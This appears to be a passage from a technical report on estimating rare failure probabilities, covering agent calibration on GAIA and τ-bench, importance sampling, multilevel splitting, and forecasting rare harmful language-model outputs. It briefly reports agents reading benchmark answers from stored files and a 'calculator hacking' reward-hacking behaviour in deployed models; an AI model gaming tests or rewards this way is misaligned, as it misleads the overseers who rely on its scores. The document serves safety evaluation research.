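| τ-bench, GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. They suggest that the simulated customers' replies in τ-bench may give the agent a clue about whether it has succeeded, and that open-ended work on the web offers fewer clues. On GAIA, both calibration and discrimination were somewhat worse for harder questions.

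Part of the improvement in calibration comes from higher success rates. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a calibration score equal to its success rate, so the score depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a calibration score of 0.79 on GAIA and succeeded 79.2% of the time, so its score was no better than if it had always reported 100% confidence. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower calibration score, but that score was well above its success rate of 46.7%, and its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.57 for the newer model.

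GPT-5.5 shows a more convincing improvement. It is the only model in the table whose Brier score on GAIA is better than it would get by giving every task the same confidence, and on τ-bench it is very slightly better (0.844 compared with 0.837). An operator could estimate that constant from a sample of past tasks, so an agent's own estimates are worth using as probabilities only if they beat it. An agent that fails this test may still rank tasks usefully, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

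The τ-bench results are less certain because they cover only 26 tasks. GPT-5.5 failed on about a fifth of its attempts, the equivalent of five tasks, and its AUROC could change considerably if it had failed on a different few. Rabanser and colleagues also report that withholding the least confident answers on τ-bench helped noticeably only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.5's AUROC of 0.72.

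An agent can also appear to predict its success well because it has found the answers. When Rabanser and colleagues audited their GAIA tests, they found that agents could read the right answer in a stored file or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. They blocked access to these sources before producing the final results.

Calibration on one kind of task doesn't carry over reliably to another. Claude Opus 4.5 stood out as well calibrated on GAIA, but its estimates were 34 points too high when Kaddour and colleagues tested it on finished patches from SWE-bench Pro. The methods also differed, since the GAIA agent could review everything it had done, while the agent judging a patch saw only the result. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one of the 15 models that was consistently underconfident on GAIA. An operator who wants to use an agent's stated confidence therefore has to check it on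 tasks like the ones the agent will perform, using verified labels.

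## How can a very small failure probability be estimated?

A tester can estimate a very small failure probability by running most tests in situations where failure is likely, then weighting the results to correct for that choice. In simulations of cars, robots, aircraft and rockets, this takes far fewer tests than choosing situations at random. But the estimate can be too low if the tests miss a kind of failure, and it applies to the simulator, which may differ from the real world.

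### What does a run without failures show?

In plain sampling, the tester draws situations at random from the operating distribution and counts failures. If the failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. A tester who sees no failures in n tests can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

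The car company in the earlier example needed an at-fault accident rate below one per 100 million miles. To show this with 95% confidence, its car would have to drive 300 million miles without such an accident. Even a car twice as safe as required would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without one.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the same calculation for road deaths in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Strictly, the count would start again whenever the developer changed the software, because the earlier miles tested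 a different system.

The most critical aircraft software has an even stricter target, about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Testing one copy for the necessary three billion hours would take about 340,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) also rejected the common workaround of running several separately written programs and assuming that they fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million hours. But if 1% of one program's failures coincide with failures of the other, they fail together once in a million hours. Ruling out such a small overlap takes about as much testing as measuring the combined failure rate directly.

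Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an observer initially considers every failure rate equally likely, then sees a system run for t hours without failing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s), which is only 50% when s equals t. To be much more confident than this, an observer must have had strong reasons to trust the system before the test. Littlewood and Strigini found that other evidence, such as a careful development process, was too weak to justify confidence in extremely low failure rates.

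### Importance sampling

A tester who can choose the situations, as in a simulator, doesn't have to test them as often as they occur in use. Let P(x) be the frequency of situation x in use, and Q(x) the frequency with which the tester chooses it. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) leaves the failure rate unchanged:

p = Σ P(x) · f(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · f(x)

The tester therefore draws situations from Q, gives each failure a score of P(x)/Q(x) and each success a score of 0, and averages the scores. This method is called importance sampling, and P(x)/Q(x) is called the weight. If the tester chooses a situation ten times as often as it occurs, a failure there counts one-tenth as much. As long as Q(x) is above zero wherever the system can fail, the estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals p.

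The choice of Q determines how much the estimate varies between repetitions. The variance of one score is

Σ P(x)² · f(x)/Q(x) − p²

which is smallest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x) · √f(x), as Uesato and colleagues prove. Suppose 1% of situations are dangerous and the system fails in them with probability 0.01, while in the ordinary 99% it fails with probability 0.000001. The failure rate p is then about 0.000101.

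| | Dangerous situations | Ordinary situations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of situations in use | 1% | 99% |
| Probability of failure | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Share of tests under the square-root rule | 50.3% | 49.7% |
| Weight of a failure | 0.0199 | 1.99 |

Plain sampling needs (1 − p)/(p · 0.1²) tests, or about 990,000, to estimate p with a standard error of 10% of p. The square-root rule needs about 39,000 tests.

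Sampling in proportion to f(x) itself, instead of its square root, would need 990,000 tests, the same as plain sampling. About 99% of the tests would go to dangerous situations. Failures in ordinary situations would almost never appear, but each would have a weight of 101, so they would account for most of the variance. The two rules agree only if f(x) is always 0 or 1, in which case the best choice is to test only situations where the system fails, in proportion to how often they occur.

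The standard error also doesn't show how uneven the results are. In about 98% of experiments with 39,000 tests, the system would not fail in any ordinary situation. In most of the others, it would fail in a single ordinary situation, which would raise the estimate by about half of p.

### Using a failure predictor to choose the tests

The square-root rule requires f(x), which the tester doesn't know. Uesato and colleagues replace it with f̂(x), the output of a learned failure predictor. Training the predictor on the finished agent is difficult because there are too few failures. Their median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes and had been trained for fewer than 300,000.

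They trained the predictor on earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often. The training process had already recorded these runs, so they needed no extra episodes. The predictor's inputs were the starting condition, how far the agent's training had progressed, and, where relevant, how much random noise the training process had added to its actions. The tester could then use the predictor on the finished agent.

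This works if the weaker versions fail in situations similar to those where the finished agent fails. Suppose an early version fails 100 times as often as the finished agent in every situation. The predictor then has 100 times as many failures to learn from when working out which situations are difficult. It may overestimate how often the finished agent fails, but multiplying every prediction by the same number doesn't change which situations the tester chooses. If the finished agent fails in entirely different ways, data from the weaker versions won't help.

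The estimator has three steps.

1. Draw a situation from the operating distribution and keep it with probability √f̂(x). If it is not kept, draw another.
2. Run the agent in the situation that was kept. Score 1/√f̂(x) for a failure and 0 for a success. Repeat steps 1 and 2 for the chosen number of tests, then average the scores.
3. Multiply this average by the mean of √f̂(x) over a much larger set of situations drawn from the operating distribution. This only requires the predictor, so it costs little.

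Errors in f̂ don't bias the estimate, because the same f̂ determines both how often the tester chooses a situation and how much a failure there counts. Halving √f̂(x) for one situation halves its chance of being kept and doubles its score, so its average contribution stays the same. The estimate is biased only if the system can fail in a situation where f̂(x) = 0, because the tester will never run that situation.

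Uesato and colleagues compared this method with plain sampling in a car-racing simulator, where x was the shape of the track, and on a simulated humanoid, where x was its starting pose. The first two rows of the table show medians over five agents.

| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, plain sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
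| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3, plain sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

To find a failure, the researchers drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 starting poses, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed. For the humanoid, this reduced the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler method, which reran the starting poses that had caused failures during training, took about 10,000 episodes. It found no failures for one agent, because that agent had learned to handle all those poses.

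The predictor saved far less work in estimating the failure rate than in finding a failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats these as separate tasks, and finding the most likely failure as a third. A search can stop at the first failure, but an estimate of the rate has to account for every kind of failure.

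Even a rough estimate can help a developer choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different stages of training. After 500,000 episodes of plain sampling, 36 of the versions had never failed, so the tester could not rank them. The version chosen using the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by plain sampling. The most trained version was not the most reliable, so choosing it would not have worked either.

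### How the estimate can be falsely low

An unbiased estimator is right on average over many experiments, but a tester usually runs only one. Suppose the predictor assigns half the dangerous situations in the earlier example a failure probability of 0.000001, as if they were ordinary, instead of 0.01. In 10,000 tests under the square-root rule, the system will fail about 33 times in the dangerous situations that the predictor identifies correctly. There is a 72% chance that it won't fail in any of the dangerous situations the predictor misses, and the estimate will then be about 0.00005, half the true rate. In most of the remaining experiments, the system fails once in a situation the predictor missed, and that failure's large weight raises the estimate to about 0.0002, twice the true rate.

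A tester who gets the low estimate has little reason to doubt it, because with 33 failures of equal weight the standard error appears to be about 17%. Reducing the true standard error to 10% would take about 755,000 tests, not 39,000. With plain sampling, the tester would see only about one failure in 10,000 tests, and so would at least know that the result was imprecise.

*Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a more extreme case with two separate regions of failure. Suppose a gust of wind follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an aircraft fails if the gust is above 4 or below −4. A tester who centres the bell curve on 4 will see about half the tests fail. Gusts below −4 will occur about six times in 10 million billion tests, so the estimate will settle at half the true failure rate. To avoid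 this, Bai and colleagues search for the most likely point in each failure region and divide the tests among those points. Arief, Bai and colleagues warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) that standard checks may not reveal such an underestimate.

One safeguard is to draw some of the tests from the operating distribution. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, call this defensive importance sampling. If half the tests come from the operating distribution, no weight can exceed 2, so the method never needs more than about twice as many tests as plain sampling. Uesato and colleagues similarly suggest running plain sampling alongside the predictor's tests and using the plain estimate if plain sampling finds at least several failures. Neither method ensures that a small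 sample will include a rare kind of failure. In the example with 10,000 tests, the largest weight was only 1.5, which was already below the limit of 2.

Arief and colleagues instead estimate an upper bound on the failure rate. They train a neural network to draw a boundary around the failures, then estimate the probability of everything inside it. If the boundary encloses every failure, this probability can't be lower than the true rate, though it will be too high if the boundary is poorly drawn. The guarantee depends on failure being monotone, meaning that, once the inputs are suitably arranged, increasing any of them can't turn a failure into a success. This might hold for how hard the car in front brakes, but not for a steering disturbance, because steering left could avoid one obstacle and hit another.

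### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of failure in stages. It requires a measure of how close each run came to failure, such as the smallest gap between a car and any obstacle. The probability of a collision is the chance that the gap falls below 10 metres, times the chance that it falls below 5 metres given that it fell below 10, and so on down to zero. Each of these chances can be large enough to estimate with a modest number of runs.

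1. Run the system in 1,000 situations drawn from the operating distribution.
2. Keep the 100 that came closest to failure. The largest gap among them is the first level.
3. Copy these 100 situations until there are 1,000 again. Change each copy slightly at random, several times, and run the system after each change. Undo any change that takes the gap back above the level. Accept the other changes with probabilities that keep the situations in the same proportions as in use.
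4. Set the next level in the same way and repeat until at least a tenth of the situations end in collision. Multiply the shares that passed each level, including the final share of collisions.

Six stages with a 10% chance at each give a probability of one in a million. If the situations at each stage were independent, the standard error would be about 23%. With ten changes to each copy, this would take 51,000 runs, while plain sampling would need about 18.5 million for the same error. In practice, the copies may remain similar, which makes the error larger. All the early survivors may also lead to the same kind of failure, so splitting can miss failure regions too.

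The method also can't set levels if each run returns only success or failure, which is why Uesato and colleagues used weaker agents. Researchers have also used splitting to estimate the probability that a classifier fails near one input, a form of robustness evaluation.

### Neural bridge sampling

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaces the hard levels with a penalty that grows smoothly with distance from failure. Making the penalty stronger at each stage gradually moves the samples towards failure. The method also uses gradients, which show which change to a situation would bring it closer to failure most quickly.

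To combine the stages, the tester must estimate how the total weight of the situations changes from one stage to the next. This estimate is more accurate when the samples from the two stages overlap. The method therefore trains a neural network at each stage to transform the samples into roughly the same bell curve, which increases the overlap without extra training runs in the simulator.

Sinha and colleagues gave every method the same number of simulator runs on each problem, between 50,000 and 100,000. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of the true failure probability, calculated as the square root of their mean squared relative error over ten trials. For the racing programs, they reported only the part of the error that comes from variation between trials.

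| System | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 1 in 63,000 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, first design | 1 in 43,000 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, second design | 1 in 4,200 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing program AttentionAgentRacer | 1 in 40,000 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing program WorldModelRacer | 1 in 105,000 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

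Neural bridge sampling had the smallest error in every row, but ten trials give only a rough comparison. For the mountain car, the theoretical error of plain sampling with 100,000 runs is at least 79%, so the measured 49% was low by chance and doesn't show that splitting is worse than plain sampling there.

The mountain car is a simulated car that must climb a hill. Other researchers had formally proved that its controller would succeed from every starting position in a given range if the car started at rest. When Sinha and colleagues added a small random starting speed, the controller sometimes failed. The two racing programs had nearly the same average scores, 903 and 899, but one was about 2.6 times as likely to fail badly. An average score can therefore be a poor guide to the risk of rare failures.

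### Bayesian safety validation

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, developed a method for systems that are expensive to run and may report only success or failure. It fits a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts whether the system will fail in situations that the tester has not tried. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which also states how uncertain each prediction is. In each round, the tester runs the real system in three new situations and refits the surrogate:

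- one where the surrogate is most uncertain
- one near the predicted boundary between success and failure
- one inside the predicted failure region

The first two choices initially favour situations common in use, and the third continues to do so. On three artificial problems with known answers, the estimates were within 1% of the true failure probability after 999 tests. All three choices mattered. In a smaller experiment on one of these problems, testing only near the boundary gave an average error of 94%, because most of the tests fell in one of the two failure regions.

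Moss and colleagues then tested a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's camera. They varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator. The network failed in 571 of 999 tests, and the estimated failure probability was 0.0058. Plain sampling would have found only about six failures in the same number of tests. The estimate settled after a little over 400 tests, but the true probability is unknown.

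For systems that always give the same result in the same situation, the estimate comes from the surrogate rather than from weighted results of the real system. Errors in the surrogate can therefore bias the estimate, unlike errors in the predictor that Uesato and colleagues used. The runway test had only two inputs, so the tester could evaluate the surrogate on a grid of 250,000 points. A grid that fine would be impractical with ten inputs.

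### State-dependent proposals

A run can also fail because of a series of disturbances, none of which is unusual alone. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) chooses a new disturbance at every moment of the run. A neural network takes the system's current state and outputs the proposal Q for that moment, which is a bell curve over possible disturbances. For example, the network learns to push a pendulum further in the direction it is already leaning.

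The weight of the whole run is the product of the weights at each step, so small differences between the proposal and the operating distribution can have a large effect on it. If each weight in a run of 200 steps is 1.05, their product is about 17,000. To make the proposal resemble real failures, the method collects runs that fail or nearly fail, favours those most likely to occur in use, and trains the network to reproduce their disturbances.

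The next table gives the average error over ten trials of 50,000 runs each. The cross-entropy method repeatedly fits a distribution to the runs closest to failure. In these trials, it used the same distribution at every moment. Corso, Kim and colleagues proposed the reinforcement-learning method in 2022.

| System | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | Reinforcement learning | State-dependent |
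|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1 in 51,000 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 1 in 17,000 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 1 in 45,000 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 1 in 15,000 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The pendulum can fall left or right, but the cross-entropy method sampled falls in only one direction. Its estimates were 54% too low on average but varied by only about 5 percentage points between trials, so repeating the experiment would have made the wrong answer look more trustworthy. The state-dependent method found falls in both directions, and its estimates were 4% too low on average.

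No single study compares neural bridge sampling, Bayesian safety validation and state-dependent proposals, so the choice depends mainly on the system. Bayesian safety validation suits a system with few inputs and expensive tests. Neural bridge sampling needs a continuous measure of safety, and either gradients or an approximation to them. State-dependent proposals suit long runs with many disturbances, such as the F-16 test, which had 1,200 disturbance values per run.

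It is also unknown whether the methods remain accurate at the failure rates that matter most in aviation, such as one in a billion. To measure the methods' errors on realistic systems, the researchers needed the true failure probability, which they estimated from millions of plain simulations. They could therefore check the methods only on systems that fail fairly often, such as once in 100,000 runs.

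### What do a simulator's errors do to the estimate?

More simulator runs bring the estimate closer to the simulator's failure rate, which can differ from the real one for two reasons. The simulator may give situations the wrong frequencies, P(x), or the system may behave differently in the simulator than in reality, which changes f(x). In the earlier example, if 2% of real situations are dangerous instead of 1%, the true failure rate is twice the estimate, and the standard error of 10% does not account for this difference.

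The probability of a rare failure is especially sensitive to how often extreme conditions occur. In the runway test, the approach angle followed a bell curve with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. If a detector failed only when the angle was more than 2 degrees from the mean, its failure probability would be about 0.00006. If the real standard deviation were 0.6 degrees, the probability would be about 0.0009, nearly 14 times as high. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate depends largely on the assumed frequencies and recommend learning them from flight data.

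With importance sampling, the tester can check, without running the system again, how much the frequencies of situations affect the estimated failure probability. Replacing P(x) in the weights gives the estimate for a different operating distribution. This works only if the original tests included enough of the situations that are common in the new distribution.

Finding errors in the system's simulated behaviour requires comparing it with the real world. Moss and colleagues suggest flying a sample of the simulated approaches that are safe to fly and checking that the detector gives the same results as in simulation. This leaves out the dangerous approaches, where many of the failures may be. Sinha and colleagues warn that a gap between the simulated and real distributions could make people overconfident in a system. They suggest looking for unfamiliar inputs once the system is in use, or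 calculating the highest failure probability over a range of plausible distributions.

Events missing from the simulator can matter more than any sampling error. Suppose that once every 10,000 miles, a self-driving car meets something the simulator can't produce, and that it has an at-fault accident in 1% of those cases. This adds one accident per million miles, 100 times the company's limit, but no simulated test can reveal it. About three million real miles would give a 95% chance of at least one such accident. Road testing can therefore reveal large errors in the simulator, although confirming a rate of one accident in 100 million miles would take hundreds of millions of miles.

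## Can the probability of a rare language model output be estimated?

Researchers can estimate the probability of some rare language model outputs from far fewer samples than they would need to count how often those outputs occur, but individual estimates are often wrong by a factor of ten or more. They have tested estimates of the lowest probabilities only on very small models, and their tests on commercial models have covered more common behaviour.

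Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in 100 million. At a billion queries a day, it would give about ten dangerous answers daily. A test of 100,000 queries would have a 0.1% chance of producing one.

The output is random both because users send different prompts and because the model usually picks its tokens at random, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. For a prompt x, f(x) accounts for the random choice of tokens, and p also accounts for the variety of prompts.

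### Searching for prompts that produce a token

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, removed the randomness of sampling by always taking the model's most probable next token. They asked what share of prompts would make the model output a particular target token. They used eight prompt distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or fragments of Python code ending in a colon. Each token in a prompt was drawn independently, so most prompts were nonsense, but Wu and Hilton could calculate the exact probability of any prompt, which importance sampling requires.

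They used transformers with one, two and four layers. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 4.3 billion random prompts from each distribution, about 100 billion runs in total, which would be impractical with a large model. For each model and distribution, they chose 256 target tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs. With that many runs, plain sampling would produce even the most likely target less than once on average.

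Two of their methods use importance sampling, which favours prompts likely to produce the target and then corrects for that choice.

- **Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS)** adjusts each position in the prompt separately. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token would raise the target's logit, then multiplies that token's probability by exp(s/T), where s is the estimated rise and T is a constant. With T = 1, a token that raises the logit by 2 becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to a token with no effect.
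- **Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS)** changes one token of a prompt at a time, favouring changes that raise the target's logit. Because it scores the whole prompt, it can find combinations that ITGIS would miss, such as a target that appears only when the last two tokens match.

### Extrapolating from activations

The other two methods fit a distribution to the model's logits or activations (the numbers in its internal layers) and extrapolate to estimate the target's probability. They don't need to find a prompt that produces the target.

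Gaussian Logit Difference fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. Suppose the gap averages −10 with a standard deviation of 2. The target has the highest logit only when the gap reaches zero, which is five standard deviations above average and has a probability of about one in 3.5 million. If the standard deviation were 1.9, the probability would be about one in 14 million, so a small error in the fit can greatly change the estimate.

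Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits the final activations for each prompt into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target and one containing everything else. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 prompts into 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations. The estimate is the share of these sets that produce the target. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently. If large values of one part never occur with large values of the other, many of the artificial combinations are impossible and the estimate can be far too high.

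Both importance-sampling methods did better than QLD. Gaussian Logit Difference was barely better than using the best single estimate for every token. ITGIS did better on smaller models and MHIS on larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

Wu and Hilton still consider extrapolation worth pursuing, because an output's probability can be easy to estimate even when a search for an input that produces it fails. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that finding an input for a chosen output is computationally infeasible. A search would find nothing, but treating the function's output as random gives a good estimate of the chosen output's probability.

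### How should an estimate of zero be scored?

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss, r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and importance sampling returns zero whenever its search finds nothing. They therefore passed all the estimates through a fitted curve that replaced zeros with small positive numbers.

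Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that fitting this curve requires true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. They also object to QLD's assumption of independence, and found that QLD overestimates most for the rarest tokens. Their alternative score, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, needs no such curve. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, it is

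loss = p^(α−2) · ∫ (t − p)/(t + ε)^α dt, with t running from p to p̂

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p̂ is zero. The constant α determines how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. With α = 1.5, a tenfold error in either direction gives a loss of about 3. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss. For any α, the loss is lowest when the estimate equals the true probability.

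### Splitting in the space of activations

Parulekar and Liu's own method, GA-AMLS, applies multilevel splitting to activations in four steps.

1. Run the model on 65,536 random prompts and fit a distribution to the final activations. The fitted distribution has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a bell curve.
2. Take 2,000 sets of activations and score each by the target's logit minus the highest other logit.
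3. Keep the top 40% and copy them until there are 2,000 again. Change each copy in 900 small random steps that follow the fitted distribution, rejecting any step that takes the score below the level just passed.
4. Repeat until the level reaches zero, where the target wins. Multiply the shares that passed each level.

A probability of one in 10 million takes about 18 levels. The table gives each method's average loss on Wu and Hilton's eight distributions.

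| Model and loss | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, α = 1.5 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| Two layers, α = 1.5 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| Four layers, α = 1.5 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| One layer, α = 2 | 83,800 | 312,000 | 8 | 670 |
| Two layers, α = 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Four layers, α = 2 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

Importance sampling ranks last here, although it ranked first in Wu and Hilton's comparison. Estimates of zero probably account for much of the reversal. With α = 1.5 and the ε used for these figures, an estimate of zero for a probability of one in 10 million has a loss of about 334, and a different ε would change that loss considerably. Parulekar and Liu also corrected an error in the QLD code that had made QLD look worse.

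GA-AMLS did best when the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates equally. When the loss penalized underestimates more, QLD did better, because it tended to overestimate, while GA-AMLS sometimes gave estimates that were far too low. Someone checking for a catastrophic failure might therefore prefer QLD.

Neither method is accurate for every token. A method that was wrong by a factor of about 110 on every token would have a loss of 17, although a few very bad estimates can account for most of the average. GA-AMLS also took three to seven times as long per estimate as importance sampling, and 300 to 400 times as long as QLD.

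The true probabilities are uncertain too, because a token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, which gives a standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest appearances, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently at α = 1.5.

The accuracy of the estimates can depend heavily on which distribution is fitted. In a small test with 12 tokens on hexadecimal prompts, GA-AMLS underestimated 8% of the probabilities by a factor of at least 1,000. When Parulekar and Liu replaced the heavy-tailed distribution with a bell curve, that share rose to 92%.

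### Rare responses to a single prompt

Whether an output is harmful usually depends on the whole response rather than a single token. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability that a model responds harmfully to a given prompt. They sample from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then use importance weights to recover the original model's probability. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling from the original model and counting the harmful responses. For example, 500 responses were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

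Testing each prompt once can miss most of the prompts that sometimes lead to harm. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to the language model Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always chose its most probable token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

Rewording a request without changing its meaning could change f(x) by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is unreliable for others. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a second model to judge which responses are harmful. If the judge wrongly marks one in 1,000 harmless responses as harmful, the estimate will converge to about one in 1,000 even if the true probability is one in a million.

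### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use f(x), which they call the elicitation probability, to forecast what will happen with many more prompts than they tested. Even if no tested prompt has produced a failure, some come closer than others, and the highest values of f(x) tend to rise steadily as the number of prompts grows.

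The method converts each f(x) to a score, −ln(−ln f(x)), and takes the ten highest scores. It fits a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of how rare they are, then extends the line to rarer prompts. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 typically has an f(x) of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have an f(x) of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

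The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that under fairly general conditions the maximum of a large sample approaches one of three standard distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, whose tail gives a straight line on this scale. They support this choice by analogy with how language models improve with more training, so the assumption needs testing for each behaviour.

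The method was tested on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest f(x) among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. To save computing time, most tests measured the probability of one exact sentence rather than of any harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

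The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. A developer who makes only one forecast can't tell which group that forecast belongs to.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each prompt once. This probability can be high even if every f(x) is low. For 100,000 prompts that each have an f(x) of one in 100,000, it is 63%. These forecasts, when based on 1,000 prompts, had an average error of 1.3 on the same scale, or a factor of about 20.

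Angell and colleagues also accurately forecast the highest f(x) among new prompts. They randomly split 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% to make the forecast and 70% to check it. But each original request had 25 rewordings, so a random split would put versions of nearly every request in both groups. A real deployment would include requests unlike any in the test.

### Forecasts checked against real use

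Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared forecasts of how often OpenAI's models would misbehave with what happened after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last response from each, and had the new model write a replacement. Their forecast for each kind of misbehaviour was the share of replacements that showed it.

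Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models. The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the actual rates, but they did so after the model's release and with a method they had updated since the release.

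A high correlation is easier to achieve when some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. A stricter test is whether the forecast is more accurate than assuming that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds, but no more accurate on average. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which a developer most needs to anticipate, it was more accurate for 8.

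The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training rewards a model). The forecast rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, not from changes in users' prompts. With a perfect simulation of the environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

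This study counts failures directly and doesn't extrapolate to rarer ones. Its threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003% of responses, or 30,000 out of a billion responses a day. The dangerous answer in the opening example is 3,000 times rarer than that.

### Assumptions about future prompts and the tail

Jones and colleagues assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 uses a trick that works once in 1,000 attempts. The trick causes ten failures a day if the model receives a billion prompts a day. If people share the trick online and it becomes 100 times as common, it causes 1,000 failures a day, although the model hasn't changed. Testing on recent conversations reduces this problem for ordinary use, but attackers can change their prompts in response to the model.

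The forecast also depends on the riskiest prompts continuing the pattern of the moderately risky ones. Suppose a model always fails when a prompt contains a certain phrase, which appears in one prompt in 10 million, and the phrase has no effect on other prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 0.01% chance of including the phrase, and the problem would probably not show in the ten highest scores. At a billion prompts a day, the model would fail about 100 times a day.

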